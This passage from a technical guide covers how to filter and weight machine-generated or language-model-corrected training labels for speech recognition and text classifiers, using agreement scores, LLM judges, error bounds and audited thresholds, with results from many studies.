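Each filter discarded roughly the worst quarter of the examples. For comparison, another filter used human transcripts to discard labels with a WER above 80%. The table shows the students' WER. The benchmark column averages five test sets, and the last two columns come from SADA, a collection of mostly Saudi speech.

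| Filter | Larger student, benchmarks | Larger student, SADA | Smaller student, SADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 70.7% | 78.4% |
| Text probability | 39.4% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| Resynthesis | 39.6% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Entropy | 37.6% | 68.3% | 92.0% |
| Confidence | 37.5% | 66.2% | 78.6% |
| Agreement | 36.3% | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Speech–text similarity | 35.5% | 58.7% | 74.9% |
| Human transcripts | 35.3% | 66.9% | 66.7% |

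Filtering by agreement and speech–text similarity worked almost as well as filtering with human transcripts, and on SADA the larger student did better with these scores. But the human-transcript filter kept labels in which up to 80% of the words were wrong, so the comparison doesn't mean that the scores match careful human checking.

Filtering by text probability was worse than not filtering on SADA for both students. It also made the larger student worse on Moroccan speech, although it helped on the other four benchmarks. A language model trained mostly on standard Arabic probably assigns low probability to dialect, so the filter may have discarded correct dialect transcripts. A text-only corrector or judge could make the same mistake.

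Waheed and colleagues also measured how well three of the scores detect bad labels. They used the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a random bad label as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Agreement scored 0.82, speech–text similarity 0.77 and confidence 0.68. The larger student's results put the first two in the opposite order, with speech–text similarity ahead of agreement. The smaller student gained much less from speech–text similarity than from agreement, so a ranking of scores based on one student may not hold for another.

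A label and the second model's transcript can disagree because either one is wrong. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection (2026)* describes both cases. When a label contained words that nobody had said, the recogniser left them out, and the high CER correctly flagged the label. But a correct label also got a high CER when the recogniser mistranscribed the speech. The second model therefore needs to handle every kind of speech in the dataset, or the filter will remove difficult recordings with good labels and leave the student with easy ones.

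A third transcript, from an independent recogniser, can guide all three choices. Suppose the source model's transcript has "see you soon" and the corrector changes it to "seizure". The pipeline can use the correction if the third transcript also has "seizure", keep the original if it has "see you soon", and discard the example if it is far from both. This works only if the models make different errors. If the corrector has already seen the third transcript, agreement between the two isn't independent evidence.

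### Agreement with similar examples

Some labels are categories, such as the reason for a customer's call or whether an agent's step was right. Similar examples should usually have the same label, so comparing them can help find errors. Lang and colleagues used the *cut statistic*, a score from 2004, to find labels that differ from those of similar examples.

A pretrained model such as BERT first represents each text as a vector, and the method links each example to its nearest neighbours (Lang and colleagues used 20). A link gets the weight 1 / (1 + distance), so closer neighbours count more. For each example, J is the total weight of links to neighbours with a different label. The method then compares J with the value expected if labels had nothing to do with the text:

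Z = (J − μ) / σ

μ = (1 − q) × the sum of the weights, and σ² = q(1 − q) × the sum of the squared weights, where q is the share of all examples with the same label as this one. A low Z means the neighbours share this example's label more than expected by chance.

Take a set of film reviews, half of them labelled positive. A keyword rule has labelled "Good grief, what a dull film" positive because it contains "good". Suppose the review has four neighbours, each at a distance of 1, so every link has a weight of 0.5. Three of the neighbours are negative and one is positive:

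- J = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5
- μ = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- σ² = 0.25 × (4 × 0.25) = 0.25, so σ = 0.5
- Z = (1.5 − 1) / 0.5 = +1

A positive review with four positive neighbours at the same distance has J = 0 and Z = −2. If the filter keeps the lowest-scoring half of the reviews, it would probably keep this one and discard "Good grief".

Lang and colleagues tried the method on seven text datasets with five ways of combining keyword rules and two student models. Selecting a subset improved average accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations, with a mean gain of 3.65 points and a largest gain of about 19. They used hand-labelled examples to choose what share to keep, and keeping everything was an option. Selecting by entropy, calculated from the combined rules' probabilities, gave less accurate subsets of Yelp reviews with all five ways of combining the rules.

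The student's accuracy depends on which model produces the vectors. On film reviews, an ordinary BERT student reached 81.9% accuracy with vectors from ordinary BERT and 87.2% with vectors from a BERT already trained to classify sentiment on other data.

A label that disagrees with its neighbours could also be changed to their majority label. In the example, "Good grief" would correctly become negative. But Lang and colleagues found that relabelling largely failed to improve either the labels or the students, whereas discarding the same kind of example worked. Wrong labels often cluster among hard cases, where the neighbours are wrong too. If a correct label in such a cluster disagrees with its neighbours, relabelling adds an error, while discarding only loses one good example.

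Evidence that a label is doubtful is thus weaker than evidence for a particular replacement. This result suggests that a corrector should have information that the suspicious label's neighbours lack. It doesn't show that correction fails in general, because a language model with the recording or the original question has much more information than a vote among neighbours. Neither relabelling nor discarding helps when a group of similar examples all have the same wrong label, because each then gets a score suggesting that its label is correct.

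### A trained classifier

Someone with enough reference labels can train a classifier to predict whether a correction will help. Zhang did this for models revising their own answers. The classifier saw features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format, and decided whether to ask for a revision. Its advantage over accepting every revision is

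(harmful revisions blocked − helpful revisions blocked) / number of examples

The results ranged from a clear success to a complete failure:

| Model and task | Keep every original | Use every revision | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, yes/no reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

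For Qwen2.5, the classifier beat both simple policies. For Llama, revision produced nearly all the gain. For Qwen3 Coder, using every revision would have added more than 27 points, but using the classifier added none of that gain. In some cases, comparing a classifier only with the original answers would hide that it did worse than always using the revision. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, for example, reached 71.3% on causal reasoning with the classifier but 77.8% when it always used the revision. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the saved records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier's test data was separate from the data used to tune it.

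Zhang's classifier made its decision before the revision was generated, which saves the compute needed to generate it. A labelling pipeline usually has both the original and the revision already, so its classifier can also use the size of the edit, the kinds of words that changed and how closely each version matches a second recogniser's output.

Finding enough training examples is difficult. If 90% of labels start out right and the corrector breaks 5% of them, 500 checked lines contain only about 22 labels that the corrector broke. A small labelled set may also have limited the similar classifier in *ReHear*. Predicting whether a label is bad at all is easier. *Efficient Data Selection for Domain Adaptation of ASR Using Pseudo-Labels (2025)* trains a classifier to sort speech segments into low and high WER without estimating the exact rate. A pipeline can use this classifier to decide which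 segments to discard, but not to choose between two versions of a label.

### A language model as judge

A language model can judge transcripts from a prompt, without training examples. Chaparala and colleagues told Llama 3 8B which city's police radio a transcript came from and asked whether the transcript seemed accurate. This was the best of their realistic filters. With Qwen3-ASR as the recogniser, it lowered the labels' WER from 39.4% to 33.4% in Baltimore and from 35.6% to 28.8% in Chicago. The perfect filter, which used human transcripts, lowered WER to 9.9% in Baltimore and 11.4% in Chicago.

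The Baltimore student's WER fell from 36.1% before training to 35.0%. The Chicago student's fell from 34.4% to 30.5%, but unfiltered labels had already lowered it to 31.5%. A judge with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse in Baltimore and about the same in Chicago. More detailed instructions improved the students by only 1.7%, even though the researchers had based them on errors that they needed human transcripts to identify. The judge's main limitation may have been its lack of access to the audio.

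Corrected labels are especially hard to judge from text alone, because a corrector makes text more plausible whether or not it makes it more accurate. A text-only judge would probably score "oxycontin" above "oxyconosol", although both are wrong.

#### Confidence that means what it says

A pipeline that keeps only labels with high judge scores needs those scores to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the labels the judge rates as 95% likely to be correct should be correct. If only 80% are correct, a cut-off at 95% lets in four times as many errors as expected.

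Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct. Combining several judges improved calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes using linear probes, which take less compute. These are simple classifiers that estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activity.

Another approach is to compare the judge's scores with reference labels and convert them to the success rates they correspond to. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify (2026)* points out that earlier studies had not tested whether a conversion fitted on one task works on another. A conversion fitted on bank calls shouldn't be used to set the cut-off for medical dictation until someone has tested it there.

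#### Judges that prefer familiar text

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, because the answers from its family came from a larger or smaller model.

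Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families favoured their own, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing how one judge treats its own family and other families can mislead, because its own family may write better answers. By that comparison, Qwen seemed to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all.

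Familiarity may explain much of the effect of model family. Judges gave each token in answers from their own family about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. *Fairness or Fluency? (2026)* describes earlier evidence that judges favor text that is predictable to them and give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. A filter based on such scores could remove correct labels in those languages, where they are most needed.

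The judges' verdicts also often depended on the order of the answers. When Awuni and colleagues swapped two answers, the verdict reversed in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for Gemma. Random guessing would reverse it half the time, so the judges were often choosing a position instead of an answer. The models date from 2024, and stronger judges may do better, but it is easy to test any judge by swapping the order.

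Because of family preference, a judge related to the corrector will tend to favour the correction over the original, even when the correction is wrong. A judge unrelated to both the source model and the corrector avoids the most obvious form of this bias, but its preferences still need checking because judges can be biased in either direction. *UDA (2025)* reports that some models over-rated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others under-rated theirs by up to 38%.

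*Beyond the Surface (2025)* measures self-preference by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted judgments of the same answers. A pipeline can run a similar check on corrections, using a pilot sample with reference labels. For examples where only the original or only the correction is right, it can show the judge both versions in both orders and count how often the judge picks the wrong one. If most of the judge's mistakes favour the correction, the judge is adding to the corrector's errors. If its verdict changes with the order, the pipeline should record no preference and use another score to decide.

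## Setting the filtering threshold

A strict threshold gives the student cleaner labels, but fewer of them, and mostly from easy examples. In Kahn and colleagues' audiobook experiments on clean recordings, discarding the 10% of labels with the lowest confidence lowered the student's WER by a relative 5.2%. Discarding more made the labels cleaner but the student worse. On noisier recordings, discarding 60% produced the best student.

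The right threshold therefore depends on how bad the labels are, but many pipelines use a fixed number. *Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering* (2025) keeps a recording if three recognisers' transcripts of it differ by less than 5% CER on average. *Granary* also uses 5% CER, but measures it between a transcript and its correction. Recognisers often disagree about lines that a corrector would leave unchanged, so the same threshold can be stricter when applied to disagreement between recognisers than when applied to corrections.

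### A bound on the student's error

Lang and colleagues proved a result that combines the number of labels and their accuracy in one formula. It applies to labels with two possible values, such as positive and negative reviews. Two quantities describe the label errors:

- α is the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative.
- γ is the share of examples labelled negative that are really positive.

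The result concerns the *balanced error*, which averages the student's error rates on truly positive and truly negative examples. The *excess error* is the student's balanced error minus that of the best possible model of the same type. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

excess error ≤ 1 / (1 − α − γ) × √(d / m)

Here d grows with the flexibility of the student model, and m is the number of kept examples with the rarer of the two labels. If the ratio of the two labels stays the same, m grows in proportion to the total number kept. The square-root term is ordinary sampling error, so it halves when the number of examples quadruples.

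The factor in front accounts for wrong labels, which shrink the measured gap between good and bad students. Suppose α and γ are both 10%. A perfect student would disagree with 10% of the labels, and a student that guessed at random would disagree with 50%. Their measured error rates differ by 40 points, but their true error rates differ by 50. A 1-point difference in measured error therefore corresponds to a difference of 1 / (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.25 points in true error.

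The proof assumes that, among examples with the same true label, label errors are independent of the student's input. Lang and colleagues consider a system that labels chest X-rays by applying keyword rules to the radiologists' notes, while the student receives only the images. A rule may give the wrong label for a note, but if such errors are unrelated to how the images look, every image in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. The researchers call this assumption very restrictive.

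### A rule of thumb for random errors

If the two kinds of error are equally common, α and γ can both be written as e, the label error rate. The bound is then proportional to 1 / ((1 − 2e) × √coverage), as long as the proportions of the two labels stay the same. Making it as small as possible means making this score as large as possible:

coverage × (1 − 2e)²

Suppose a pipeline can choose among three thresholds:

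| Coverage | Label error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.32 |

The middle threshold has the highest score. The score is roughly the number of perfect labels that would be equally useful, as a share of the original set. By this measure, 1,000 labels with 20% errors are as useful as 360 perfect ones, and the best 700 of them are as useful as about 450.

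Filtering can improve the score only if the share of labels kept is larger than the full set's score, because even perfect labels can't score more than their coverage. In the example, the full set scores 0.36, so a filter that discards more than 64% of the labels can't improve on it. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, the full set scores 0.81, and discarding more than 19% lowers the score even if every remaining label is right.

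A similar calculation shows when to loosen a threshold. For n labels with an average error rate e, let s = n(1 − 2e), so that the score is proportional to s² / n. Adding a few labels with an error rate of e′ raises this if 2(1 − 2e′) is larger than 1 − 2e, or

e′ < 25% + e / 2

When 10% of the kept labels are wrong, adding more labels helps as long as fewer than 30% of the new ones are wrong. In the example, the last 30 labels in every 100 contain 13 of the 20 errors, an error rate of 43%, so the filter should remove them.

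### Where the rule fails

The rule fails for systematic errors, because these depend on the input. If a corrector always changes "oxiconazole" to "oxycontin", training on more recordings of the word only reinforces the student's mistake, even if the overall label error is below 1%. Filtering can also increase the share of such errors in the training set. If 5 labels in 100 have a systematic error that the score can't detect and 15 have random errors that it can, removing exactly those 15 leaves 5 bad labels in 85, an increase from 5% to about 5.9%.

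The rule fits whole sentences only loosely, because a sentence can be mostly right. If 5% of words are wrong at random, only 36% of 20-word lines contain no error. Counting the remaining lines as wrong would put e at 64%, and the formula does not make sense above 50%. *Alternative Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) instead describes the trade-off in terms of tokens, with the proportion of wrong tokens rising as more labels are kept. For speech, using the WER of the labels as e therefore makes more sense.

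The police recordings of Chaparala and colleagues allow a rough check. The table uses their results for Qwen3-ASR, with hours in place of coverage:

| City and filter | Hours kept | Label WER | Hours × (1 − 2e)² | Student WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, no filter | 23.7 | 39.4% | 1.1 | 36.0% |
| Baltimore, language-model judge | 16.1 | 33.4% | 1.8 | 35.0% |
| Baltimore, human transcripts | 5.6 | 9.9% | 3.6 | 32.8% |
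| Chicago, no filter | 23.9 | 35.6% | 2.0 | 31.5% |
| Chicago, language-model judge | 18.2 | 28.8% | 3.3 | 30.5% |
| Chicago, human transcripts | 9.2 | 11.4% | 5.5 | 27.0% |

The rule ranks the filters correctly in both cities. But Whisper's unfiltered Chicago labels had a WER of 62%, which is outside the formula's range, and training on them still lowered Whisper's own WER from 43.5% to 39.9%.

### Filtering corrected transcripts

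Ding and Qian tested a threshold on labels that a language model had corrected. These are their results for Mandarin meetings:

| Labels for the YouTube audio | Student WER |
|---|---|
| None (hand-labelled speech only) | 17.7% |
| Uncorrected | 15.9% |
| All corrections by Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.9% |
| All corrections by Yi-Large | 16.2% |
| All corrections by Yi-Large, with a prompt that also asks for the WER | 15.8% |
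| The same, keeping only edits of up to 10% | 15.0% |
| Second round | 14.2% |
| Third round | 13.9% |

Filtering accounted for 0.8 of the 0.9 points gained in the first round, which supports filtering these corrections. However, Ding and Qian compared a 10% threshold only with no filter, so 5% or 20% might have worked better. They do not report how many hours passed the filter or give a result for filtered but uncorrected labels.

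They used the same threshold for translating Spanish speech into English. Whisper first trained on 185 hours of phone calls with reference translations, then translated 868 hours of YouTube audio, and Llama 3 corrected the results. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training data | Callhome (calls) | Fisher (calls) | Common Voice (read speech) |
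|---|---|---|---|
| Reference translations | 33.5 | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| Plus uncorrected translations | 33.2 | 64.0 | 36.9 |
| Plus corrected and filtered translations | 34.0 | 64.7 | 37.3 |

The gains are small but appear on all three test sets. Ding and Qian suggest that the language model helped by producing varied translations. This is hard to reconcile with the filter, which discards any correction that changes more than a tenth of the words. The filter would usually have rejected a good translation that used different wording, so the remaining corrections were probably small repairs.

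### Seven thresholds on the same data

The most detailed comparison of thresholds comes from Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*. They compressed Whisper Large v2 into a student with about half as many parameters, using more than 21,000 hours of English speech from nine public datasets. All the recordings came with transcripts, but they trained the student on Whisper's transcripts because their formatting was consistent. They used the original transcripts only for filtering, discarding a recording if the WER between the two versions was above the threshold.

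In this table, "familiar" is the student's average WER on 11 validation sets from the same sources as the training data. "New" is its average on three sets from other sources.

| Threshold | Discarded | Familiar | New | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 6% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 12.1% |
| 40% | 12% | 13.3% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 24% | 13.1% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| 15% | 32% | 13.0% | 7.4% | 11.7% |
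| 10% | 45% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 12.6% | 7.3% | 11.4% |

Removing the worst 6% of labels produced 1.3 of the 2.0 points gained overall, and nearly all of the gain on new sources. Tightening the threshold from 10% to 5% removed another 15% of the data without improving overall results. Most of the benefit thus came from removing terrible labels, such as passages that Whisper had invented. Removing slightly flawed labels helped much less, and only on familiar sources. Some of that smaller gain may reflect style, since the strict filter is more likely to keep lines where Whisper's wording matches the dataset's conventions.

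A pipeline without human transcripts can't copy this filter, and a threshold of 10% on edit size would let through worse labels.

The results also contradict the rule of thumb. Whisper's own WER on the familiar sets was 12.8%. If the training labels were about as accurate, the full set would score about 0.55, and keeping 40% of it could score at most 0.40. Yet the student trained on that 40% did 2 points better than the one trained on the full set. One reason is that invented passages are far from random errors. Another is that extra data helped little here. When Gandhi and colleagues trained students on random subsets, those trained on a third of the data had a WER of 11.8%, compared with 11.4% for all of it. Under the bound, we would expect a much larger loss, but this student got most of its abilities from Whisper and needed less data than a new model would.

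The value of extra data is easy to measure in the same way, by training one student on all the labels and another on a random half. If the second student does almost as well as the first, the pipeline can use a strict threshold, but if its error is much higher, a loose threshold is safer.

### How the best threshold moves

*To Distill or Not to Distill?* (Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed, 2024) applied the *Distil-Whisper* method to Arabic, training on about 100 hours of speech in the standard language and several dialects. A much looser threshold, which discarded only labels with a WER above 80%, gave the best student models overall. A threshold of 20% came close, but 10% was worse.

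The Arabic labels were much worse than the English ones. The 80% threshold removed about 28% of the Arabic examples, compared with 6% of the English ones. There was also far less Arabic audio, so each discarded hour mattered more. With the threshold at 20%, increasing the audio from about 500 to 1,000 hours lowered WER on standard benchmarks from 36.7% to 35.0%.

The studies also differed in how long they trained. Gandhi and colleagues trained every student for 10,000 steps, so a larger training set meant fewer passes through the data. They point out that longer training might have favoured looser thresholds, because the student could have made more use of the extra data. Waheed and colleagues trained every student for ten passes through its training set, which made training longer for students with more data. Compared with a fixed number of passes, a fixed number of steps favours stricter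 thresholds. Neither study varied the length of training at each threshold, so the size of its effect on the best setting is unknown.

In a smaller experiment, an intermediate threshold worked best. *Filter and Evolve* (Jin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used 10 hours of labelled audiobooks and 90 hours of unlabelled ones. With four confidence thresholds, from strict to loose, WER on the harder test set was 14.1%, 13.8%, 12.9% and 13.7%, compared with 14.1% without a filter. However, the thresholds were compared on the test set itself, which exaggerates the advantage of the best one. The paper also reports 13.9% for the confidence filter on the same data, so differences between training runs may be about as large as the differences between thresholds.

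They also filtered by WER against the reference labels. With 100 hours of labelled and 860 hours of unlabelled speech, a 10% threshold gave a WER of 10.3% on the harder test set, compared with 10.6% for a 5% threshold and 10.9% without a filter. The stricter threshold was again worse, even though this filter identified the bad labels without error.

### When keeping everything works best

A good enough source model may not need a confidence filter. Hwang, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*, trained a source model with 600 million parameters at Google and used it to label speech for a smaller student model. The source model's WER on voice searches was about 4%. The researchers tried eight confidence thresholds, but none improved the results and several made them worse.

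Their earlier study, *Large-scale ASR Domain Adaptation using Self- and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), used the same kind of filter, which averages a separate module's estimates of whether each word is right and discards recordings with a low average. Hwang and colleagues say filtering helped in that study, where the source model had 120 million parameters. That model also labelled a different kind of speech from the kind it was trained on, so its size may not be the only reason its labels needed filtering.

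The rule of thumb agrees with the later result. If 4% of words are wrong, discarding more than about 15% of the labels can't help. The student trained on these labels had a WER of 5.1%, against 5.9% for one trained on human labels, which the researchers attribute partly to more consistent formatting. (Their description of the training procedure still includes a confidence filter, so it is unclear whether the main experiments used one.)

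Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StreamHear*, got a similar result with newer models. Their student transcribes speech live, with only a fraction of a second of delay. Its labels came from a recogniser that hears the whole recording and had already trained on hand-labelled speech from the same source. The researchers kept different shares of the labels, starting with the most confident, and repeated each experiment five times:

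| Labels kept | Earnings-21 WER | Earnings-22 WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.19% | 12.46% |
| 25% | 6.92% | 11.99% |
| 50% | 6.83% | 11.86% |
| 75% | 6.72% | 11.80% |
| 100% | 6.63% | 11.76% |

Each additional quarter of the data helped, though by less each time on Earnings-22. The labels had a WER of 7.7% on Earnings-21 and 9.6% on Earnings-22, so the full sets score 0.72 and 0.65 under the rule of thumb. Keeping 25% or 50% of the data could not have beaten those scores, and keeping 75% could have done so only if the filter had removed most of the errors. Every student trained for ten passes over its data, which favoured the larger sets.

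In the *ReHear* experiments, which used calls from the same two datasets, Whisper was both the source model and the student, and training on its raw labels made the student worse. In *StreamHear*, the source model was more accurate than the student and had trained on similar calls, so the student could learn even from doubtful labels.

These results concern uncorrected labels. A corrector can introduce errors that the source model's confidence doesn't reflect, so a pipeline that needs no filter before correction may need one afterwards.

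### Judge scores on instruction data

For a chatbot's answers, the threshold usually applies to a judge's rating. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5. Based on the distribution of ratings, the researchers set the threshold at 4.5, which kept 9,229 examples, or 18%. They trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the full and filtered sets separately.

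GPT-4 rated the answers of the students trained on the filtered set higher on all four collections of test prompts. People compared the larger students on 160 prompts and preferred the one trained on filtered data on 63 and the one trained on unfiltered data on 33, with 64 ties. Students trained on 9,000 random examples did worse than those trained on the filtered ones, so the gain came from the selection, not the smaller size of the set. Every student made the same number of passes through its data, so the students trained on the filtered set took fewer training steps and still did better.

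Chen and colleagues tested one looser threshold, 4.0, which kept 39,000 examples. The student trained on these beat the one trained on everything on two of the four collections. They also trained students on random subsets of the 9,229 good examples. About 6,000 were enough to match the full 52,002, and using all 9,229 was better.

Objective tests give a more mixed picture:

| Test | 7B, filtered | 7B, all data | 13B, filtered | 13B, all data |
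|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP (reading) | 26.0 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 38.8 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The filtered students scored less than a point higher on the first three tests and about 2 points lower on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. So the best threshold can depend on what the student will be used for. A small set of polished answers may be enough to teach a style of answering, but broad knowledge seems to benefit from more examples. The automatic comparisons may also overstate the advantage of filtering, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and may be biased toward similar answers.

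Under the rule of thumb, discarding 82% of the examples could help only if at least 29% of the original answers were wrong. An error rate that high is plausible for data from 2023. A newer model's answers would usually contain fewer errors, so discarding 82% of them would be harder to justify.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

A single threshold can remove nearly all the data from a group on which the source model does badly. For example, a dataset might contain 80 hours of speech in a common accent and 20 hours in a rarer one. A confidence threshold that keeps 64 hours of the common accent and 6 of the rarer one retains 70% of the data overall, but it cuts the rarer accent's share from 20% to 9%, even though the student most needs training on that accent.

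The bound of Lang and colleagues has a version of this problem because m counts only the kept examples with the rarer label. If a filter keeps 700 examples and only 70 are negative, m is 70. Lang and colleagues suggest ranking the examples separately for each label and, if the true label proportions are known, taking enough from each ranking to match them. Their experiments used a single ranking, so they did not measure the benefit.

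The same approach works for accents, recording conditions or types of customer request. Keeping the best 70% of labels for each accent would preserve the balance between accents but admit more errors for the rarer one. An audit of the extra labels shows whether the better balance is worth the added errors. If even the best labels in a group are bad, no threshold will produce good training data, and it makes more sense to pay people to transcribe some of that group's recordings.

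If the filter scores corrections by the percentage of words changed, thresholds should be set separately for lines of different lengths. A 10% threshold discards every correction to a line of nine words or fewer, because changing even one word exceeds it. Allowing one changed word in short lines avoids this, but someone should check a sample of them, since a single wrong word can be a serious error if it is the name of a drug.

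### Weighting instead of discarding

A pipeline can also keep doubtful labels but give them less weight in training. If the errors are random, the best weight for each label is 1 − 2e, where e is its chance of being wrong, by the same reasoning as the rule of thumb. In the earlier example, the best 40% of labels have 5% errors, the next 30% have 17% and the last 30% have 43%. Their weights would be 0.90, 0.67 and 0.13, and the score would be 0.46, compared with 0.45 for the best threshold.

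That gain is small and depends on accurate estimates of e. Chaparala and colleagues tried STAR, which weights each token using the recogniser's probabilities and its internal attention scores. In all four combinations of city and recogniser, the student did worse with these weights than with unfiltered, unweighted labels. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these recordings, so the weights emphasised incorrect tokens as well as correct ones.

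Weighting is more useful for changing the balance between groups, which doesn't require an estimate of label error. Giving the rarer accent's 6 hours a higher weight would restore its share of the training, although the student would still have only 6 hours of that accent to train on.

### Choosing a threshold

Lang and colleagues tuned coverage, the share of training examples kept, by trying every share from 10% to 100% and choosing the one whose student model did best on validation examples with reference labels. Their validation sets averaged more than 2,500 examples, but a random 100 worked about as well. For labels combined by majority vote, the average gain over keeping everything, across seven datasets and two student models, was 2.9 points with 100 validation examples and 2.8 points with the full sets. With 100 examples, the chosen share did worse than keeping everything in 4 of the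 14 cases. Without any reference labels to tune on, keeping 60% had the best median result, a gain of 1.7 points.

A hundred examples were enough because filtering often changed accuracy by several points. In *StreamHear*, the last two settings differed by less than 0.1 points of WER, which is too little to detect with 100 examples. But choosing the wrong setting does little harm when the difference is that small.

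The following procedure combines an audit with a few training runs:

1. Score all the corrected labels and sort them from best to worst. Do this separately for each group that matters.
2. Divide the ranking into bands and have people check a random sample from each, as in the pilot test of the corrector.
3. Plot coverage against the error rate of everything kept so far, and use the rule of thumb to find a promising range.
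4. Train students at a few settings, including one with no filter. As a control, train one more on a random subset as large as the strictest set.
5. Compare the students on reference labels that played no part in the audit or the training. Look at each group as well as the average, and keep a separate test set for the final result.

Suppose the audit divides the labels into fifths and finds these error rates:

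| Band | Error in band | Coverage so far | Error so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 3% | 20% | 3% | 0.18 |
| Second | 7% | 40% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Third | 14% | 60% | 8% | 0.42 |
| Fourth | 26% | 80% | 12.5% | 0.45 |
| Worst fifth | 50% | 100% | 20% | 0.36 |

The score is nearly flat between 60% and 80%, so the exact threshold matters little there. Training three students, with thresholds of 60%, 80% and 100%, would cover the useful range. With 100 checked labels per band, the fourth band's true error rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%. That range is too wide to decide from the audit alone whether the band belongs in the training set, but the audit shows that the worst fifth probably doesn't.

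All the students should train for the same number of steps, as close as possible to the length of the final run. If the final run will be much longer, it is worth comparing the two best settings again at that length, because a looser threshold may overtake a stricter one. If two settings are still tied, the looser one is usually better because it keeps more of the difficult examples.

The threshold also needs to be rechecked after each round of training. As the source model improves, a threshold that once removed mostly bad labels may start to remove mostly good ones.

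## Errors that survive correction and build up over rounds

A student model can learn the right answer from labels that are often wrong, as long as the errors differ from one another. Suppose 100 callers give the surname Tomlin, and 10 of the labels contain random misspellings, such as "Tomlan" and "Tumlin". The training data then contains "Tomlin" 90 times and each misspelling once. "Tomlin" becomes the most probable output, so the student will usually write the name correctly for new callers.

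Suppose the corrector changes all 100 instances of "Tomlin" to the more common "Tomlinson", so the student never trains on the right name. If Tomlins make up 1% of callers and the corrector gets every other name right, 1% of the surnames are wrong. That is fewer errors than if every name were randomly misspelled 10% of the time, but this student will get every future Tomlin wrong, and more recordings corrected the same way won't help.

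Training can also make a systematic error more frequent. If the corrector writes "Tomlinson" for 60 of the 100 callers and nothing in the recordings shows which 60, "Tomlinson" becomes the most probable output, and a student that always writes the most probable name will get all 100 wrong. If the corrector had changed only 40 names, the same student would get all 100 right.

The student averages out errors only if it learns what the examples have in common. If it makes many passes over a small dataset, it can instead memorise each label, including the misspellings.

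### When a student does better than its labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. The small model, or supervisor, had learned each task from reference labels. The researchers compared the student with a ceiling, the same large model trained on reference labels:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

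When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model for language tasks, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards confident predictions, even ones that contradict the label, raised this to nearly 80%. Models trained on a weaker model's labels recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer.

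The kind of error in the labels matters as well as the number. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple linear classifiers, which answered science questions using features from a GPT-4-family model. They compared three sets of labels:

- When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could imitate its errors exactly. It did little better than the supervisor.
- When the errors were random, at the same overall rate, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
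- When the researchers added random errors to an imitable supervisor's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Corrected transcripts usually contain both kinds of error, so the mixed labels match them most closely. A rule such as "always write the more common name" is also very easy to imitate.

A student may avoid the errors at first and learn them later. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point requires reference labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in a mathematical model with plentiful data. The student corrects labels early in training,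 but training for too long can undo the improvement.

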